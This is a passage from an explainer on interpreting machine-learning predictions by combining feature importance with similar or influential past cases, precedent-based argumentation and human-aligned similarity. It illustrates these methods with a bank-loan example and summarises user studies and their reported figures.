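Combining the two can also expose a pattern that the present case cannot show. One model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and it tended to answer yes if the second sentence reused words from the first, so it could conclude from "The banker is in a tall building" that the banker is tall. Every word of the second sentence in these test pairs also appears in the first, so feature importance can only highlight repeated words, whether or not the repetition matters. The training pairs also contain words that are not repeated, so highlighting the repeated ones there suggests that the repetition matters. Depending on the methods combined, the top word was a repeated one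 in 38% to 81% of cases, compared with 17% for a word chosen at random.

Combining methods doesn't always help. In film reviews that contained a numerical rating, the model relied partly on that rating. Replacing the rating with the opposite extreme, such as a 1 in a positive review, reversed 38% of the predictions. Feature importance alone put a rating among the top five words for 64% or 78% of the reviews, depending on the method. The combinations did so for between 48% and 99%.

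Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for unknown faults, and with each kind of explanation they found something they had missed with the other. They noticed nothing odd when they read the training tweets that influenced a hate-speech model's mistakes, but feature importance showed that the model relied on full stops, "@" and "you". For a model that answered yes-or-no questions, the influential training questions showed that it relied on the form "Is X the same as Y?". Changing this to "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but it reversed only 23%.

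They then planted misleading words in the training reviews, for example by adding one of six neutral adjectives to the positive reviews. Nine graduate students who worked with similar models tried to identify the planted words from ten reviews that the model had got wrong. The students could also type in their own text to see how the model responded.

| Explanation | Planted words identified | Average number of tries on the model | Average time |
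|---|---|---|---|
| Influential cases | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| Feature importance | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 minutes |
| Influential cases with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 minutes |

Most students who saw only influential cases gave up early. This supports Fresz and colleagues' complaint that past cases need too much interpretation, at least for long texts. Another way of choosing cases may have worked better, because the study used relative influence, which Nematov and colleagues found often hides planted rules. The difference between the other two rows is less certain because there were only nine participants. The students also knew that every prediction was wrong, so the study measured how well people diagnose a known error, which is easier than noticing one.

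### An applicant unlike anyone in the file

A model produces an output even for a case far outside its training data. Suppose someone with ten missed payments applies to the bank with three past borrowers. The model predicts a loss of 10 × €1,760, or about €17,600. Feature importance attributes all of this to the missed payments, and the attributions add up exactly to the prediction, as they always do. But no past borrower missed more than four payments, so the bank doesn't know what happens after ten.

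A list of similar cases can show this, because the officer would see that even the closest borrower is very different from the applicant. A list of influential cases would not help, because the borrower with four missed payments is at the top of that list for every applicant. But a list of similar cases can hide the problem if the bank calls the three nearest records "similar applicants" without giving their details.

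Some professionals ask for this kind of warning. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who use AI systems at work. A radiologist wanted the software to warn him when a scan didn't match the training data, or when features such as the thickness of the image slices might make the software less reliable.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to how similar a past case is to the current one. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, asked 89 people to rate explanations from a system that predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Each explanation included the most similar past drinker. The degree of similarity affected how convincing people found the explanation and how much they would trust the system in future. Less similar cases seemed to get lower ratings, but Gates and colleagues say they can't be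 sure.

A bank could also give the warning without showing any past case. It could print the distance to the nearest record next to the feature contributions, or state that no past borrower had missed more than four payments. Either option would be shorter and reveal less about other customers.

### Different treatment of similar people

A loan officer told Lee and colleagues about two friends in "very similar situations". The system had approved one and refused the other, and he couldn't tell them why. Explaining only the refusal would not have revealed the conflict, because the explanation would not have included the approved friend's case.

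Once the officer knows about both cases, feature importance becomes useful again, because the bank can use the approved friend as the reference case. If the friend differs only in having two more years in the job, those two years account for the whole difference in score, and the officer can ask whether they justify the refusal.

People can disagree about whether two applicants are similar enough to deserve the same result. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, use a stricter test that doesn't depend on judging similarity. It only requires knowing which direction of each input favours which outcome. Two cases conflict if one is at least as strong as the other on every input but got the worse result. For example, the bank's decisions would conflict if it approved someone with €50,000, three years in the job and one missed payment, but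 rejected someone with €60,000, three years in the job and no missed payments.

The bank's formula can't produce this conflict, because more income, more years and fewer missed payments always raise the score. If an officer finds one in the file, someone entered a wrong fact, the bank changed its formula, or an employee overrode it. All of these are worth investigating, and the contributions for a single applicant wouldn't reveal any of them.

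Prakken and Ratsma counted the conflicts in three public datasets:

| Records | Number | Share without a conflict | Records to remove to end all conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% | 26 |
| University admissions | 500 | 79.8% | 16 |
| Telecom customers who stayed or left | 7,032 | 48.4% | 798 |

The telecom figures do not show unfair treatment, because the customers decided whether to leave, and two people with the same contract can choose differently. The share of conflicting records also depends on the size of the dataset. In a random sample of 500 telecom customers, 84.2% of the records were free of conflict, because a smaller dataset contains fewer people to compare.

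Conflicts among past outcomes can still show when a prediction is less reliable. The best model for the telecom data scored 0.89 on records without a conflict and 0.72 on records with one, on a scale where 1 means no errors. An officer who sees that similar customers had different outcomes therefore has a reason to distrust the prediction, and a feature-importance table would not show this conflict.

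### Arguing from precedent

In some fields, the accepted way to justify a decision is to compare it with past cases. A property valuer supports an estimate with recent sales of comparable houses and adjusts for the differences. In legal systems that follow precedent, courts have to decide similar cases similarly, so a lawyer who cites an earlier judgment gives the court a reason, not just an illustration.

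Prakken and Ratsma take an example from US trade-secrets law. In an earlier case, the court found for a company whose competitor had obtained its secret by deceiving it. In the new case, a competitor bribed a different company's employee instead. That company cites the earlier judgment. The competitor argues that the cases differ because it deceived nobody and anyone could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart. The company replies that bribery is just as dishonest as deception, and that the secret in the earlier case was available elsewhere too.

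They turned this form of argument into an explanation method for models with two possible outcomes. The method first looks for a conclusive past case, such as the rejected applicant with €60,000, two years in the job and one missed payment, who was at least as strong as our applicant on every input.

If that record is missing, the bank may have to argue from a weaker one:

1. **Citing:** The bank cites a past applicant whom it rejected with €40,000, two years in the job and one missed payment.
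2. **Distinguishing:** A critic objects that our applicant earns €10,000 more.
3. **Compensating:** The bank replies that her shorter time in the job makes up for this.
4. **Citing a counterexample:** The critic points to an applicant whom the bank approved with €50,000, three years and one missed payment.
5. **Answering it:** The bank replaces the income in its own precedent with our applicant's. This produces an imaginary applicant with €50,000, two years and one missed payment. If the bank would reject that person, it must also reject our applicant, who has a year less.

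In the last step, the officer can see exactly what the argument assumes, and can easily test it by entering the imaginary applicant into the model. She scores 5 + 4 − 3 = 6, so the bank would indeed reject her. A plain list of past cases contains no such statement for the officer to test.

However, the method can defend almost any decision, because the bank may always claim that a difference doesn't matter, even if it can offer nothing to offset that difference. Prakken and Ratsma prove that the defending side can always win if it has a suitable case to cite. An officer should look at what the bank had to assume and ignore who wins. If the past cases clearly require the opposite result, the method shows that defending the decision would make the file inconsistent.

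Prakken and Ratsma tested the method by computer only. They checked how often a past case settled the matter in favour of a model's prediction:

| Records | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| University admissions | 95.1% | 68.8% |
| Telecom customers, sample of 500 | 75.6% | 59.3% |
| Telecom customers, all | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The lack of such a precedent is therefore a mild warning sign in the smaller files, but it is nearly useless in the full telecom file, where records conflict so often that almost any prediction has a precedent. The figure for wrong predictions in the admissions data is also based on few cases, because the model made few errors on its 500 records.

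The method also left too much choice. In the full datasets, an average of 77 to 106 past cases tied for the best precedent, so whoever presents the explanation could pick a convenient one. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, reduced this to two to six. They prefer the past case with the fewest inputs on which the present case is weaker, and break ties by the number of inputs that match exactly. They call their rule somewhat ad hoc and didn't test whether people find the chosen cases more useful.

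A precedent argument can still be unfaithful to the model. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that their method shows how someone could justify the decision by another form of reasoning, not how the model reached it. Van Woerkom and colleagues warn that the argument may be a rationalisation unless its rules reflect how the model actually works. The method also assumes that each input always pushes the decision in one direction, so it can't represent a model that rates people with two to four years in a job above people with more.

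A court also hears facts that a bank's file may not contain. Two bank managers told Lee and colleagues about customers whose bankruptcies followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster. A lawyer would immediately distinguish these cases from ordinary bankruptcies, but the lending system gave the managers little opportunity to record the difference. An argument built from the system's inputs would leave it out as well.

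### Showing where two cases agree and differ

A simpler combination is to print the past case next to a short table showing how it resembles and differs from the present one. This should save the officer some of the work of comparing the two. In the pub study, Gates and colleagues compared four versions: the most similar case alone, that case with such a table, that case with the same information in sentences, and that case with a counterexample, the most similar person with the opposite result.

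Neither the table nor the sentences got significantly better ratings than the case alone. Each case had only five facts, though, so people could easily compare cases without help. When people also saw the counterexample, they found the explanation less convincing and trusted the system less than when they saw only the supporting case.

For a plausibility check, lower ratings may be a good sign. The system was wrong about roughly half of the 12 people in the study, and participants weren't told which predictions were wrong. Someone who sees a similar drinker with the opposite result has good reason to be less convinced. Gates and colleagues cite an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues in which counterexamples made little difference overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was wrong. Neither result establishes that counterexamples help people catch errors, because Gates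 and colleagues asked participants only for ratings, not to accept or reject the predictions.

A table of shared features can also mislead if it doesn't show whether each feature counts for or against the decision. Suppose our applicant and a rejected past applicant both have a good income. The table would list this as a similarity, although a good income is no reason to reject either of them. Gates and colleagues cite a proposal by McSherry to list supporting and opposing features separately. The bank could do this by including the sign of each feature's contribution in the table.

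### Learning what people consider similar

All of these comparisons work better if the model and the officer treat the same cases as similar, but they often don't. For example, a network that separates butterflies from moths may have similar internal values for two butterflies that look nothing alike.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, trained networks to match human judgments of similarity as well as to classify. They showed people a picture and asked which of two others looked more like it, collecting 4,000 answers for butterflies and moths and 2,000 for chest X-rays. Training penalized the network for each wrong classification and each time it failed to place the picture people chose clearly closer to the first than the other one.

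They then asked members of the public to classify new pictures. Participants saw the closest example from each class but not the network's prediction.

| How the network chose the examples | Butterfly or moth | Healthy or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| At random within each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Training with human judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The ordinary network's examples did no better than random ones for X-rays, and considerably worse than random ones for butterflies. So when past cases do poorly in an experiment, the reason may be how the researchers measured similarity, and better measures could make past cases much more useful.

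But the study doesn't show that people would catch more of a model's errors. Participants had no prediction to reject, and the ordinary networks were right about 97% of the time, more often than people were with any of these examples. A better match with human perception could also increase over-reliance. When Liu and colleagues showed the nearest example from the class the network predicted and the farthest from the other class, accuracy rose to 97.8% for butterflies and 90.0% for X-rays. This selection steers people towards the prediction, so it would also steer them towards the network's mistakes, and Liu and colleagues don't recommend it in practice.

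They also warn against choosing examples with one network to justify another network's prediction, which they call persuasion. Training a single network to predict and to choose examples avoids this, but it can learn the prejudices of the people who judge similarity. If a bank's loan officers regard everyone from a poor district as alike, the model may learn to do the same, and the past cases it selects would look reasonable to those officers.
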